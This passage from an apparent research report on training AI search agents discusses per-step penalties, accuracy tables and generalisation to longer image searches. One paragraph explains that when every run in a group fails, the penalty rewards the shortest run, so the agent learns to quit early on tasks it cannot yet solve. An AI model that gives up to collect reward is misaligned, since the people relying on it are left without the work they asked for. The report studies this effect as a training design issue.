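|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after 4 decisions | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Correct after 16 decisions | 1 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
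| Wrong after 4 decisions | 0 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Wrong after 16 decisions | 0 | −0.32 | −0.80 |

With a penalty of λ per decision, six more decisions are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points at λ = 0.02, or 30 points at λ = 0.05. Both penalties shortened the searches. The smaller penalty left accuracy about the same (47.7%, compared with 48.0% without a penalty), while the larger penalty reduced it. On less precise instructions, the smaller penalty raised average accuracy from 26.0% to 32.3%. Each setting had only one training run, and the run with the smaller penalty also used a slightly different memory configuration.

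When every run in a group fails, a per-step penalty gives the shortest run a positive advantage. The agent therefore learns to give up sooner on tasks it can't yet solve. GRPO would make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Chen and colleagues compare runs as RLOO does, without that division.

### Longer runs than in training

An agent may get more steps in use than in training, but there is little direct evidence on how this affects it. Wan and colleagues allowed 15 steps in training and 25 in testing for every reward they compared, so their results don't show whether the ten extra steps helped.

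Chen and colleagues kept the step limit at 16 but made the task longer. They trained one version of their search tool only on searches that need three images in a row, and another on a mixture of searches that need one, two or three. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Images needed | Trained on three only | Trained on one to three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 48.0 | 76.3 |
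| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training on mixed lengths helped at every length up to three images, but both versions almost always failed at four. The step limit didn't cause these failures, since a perfect four-image search needs only five decisions. The four-image test also had more pictures to search (600 instead of about 450) and more misleading ones, so the extra length may not explain the whole drop.
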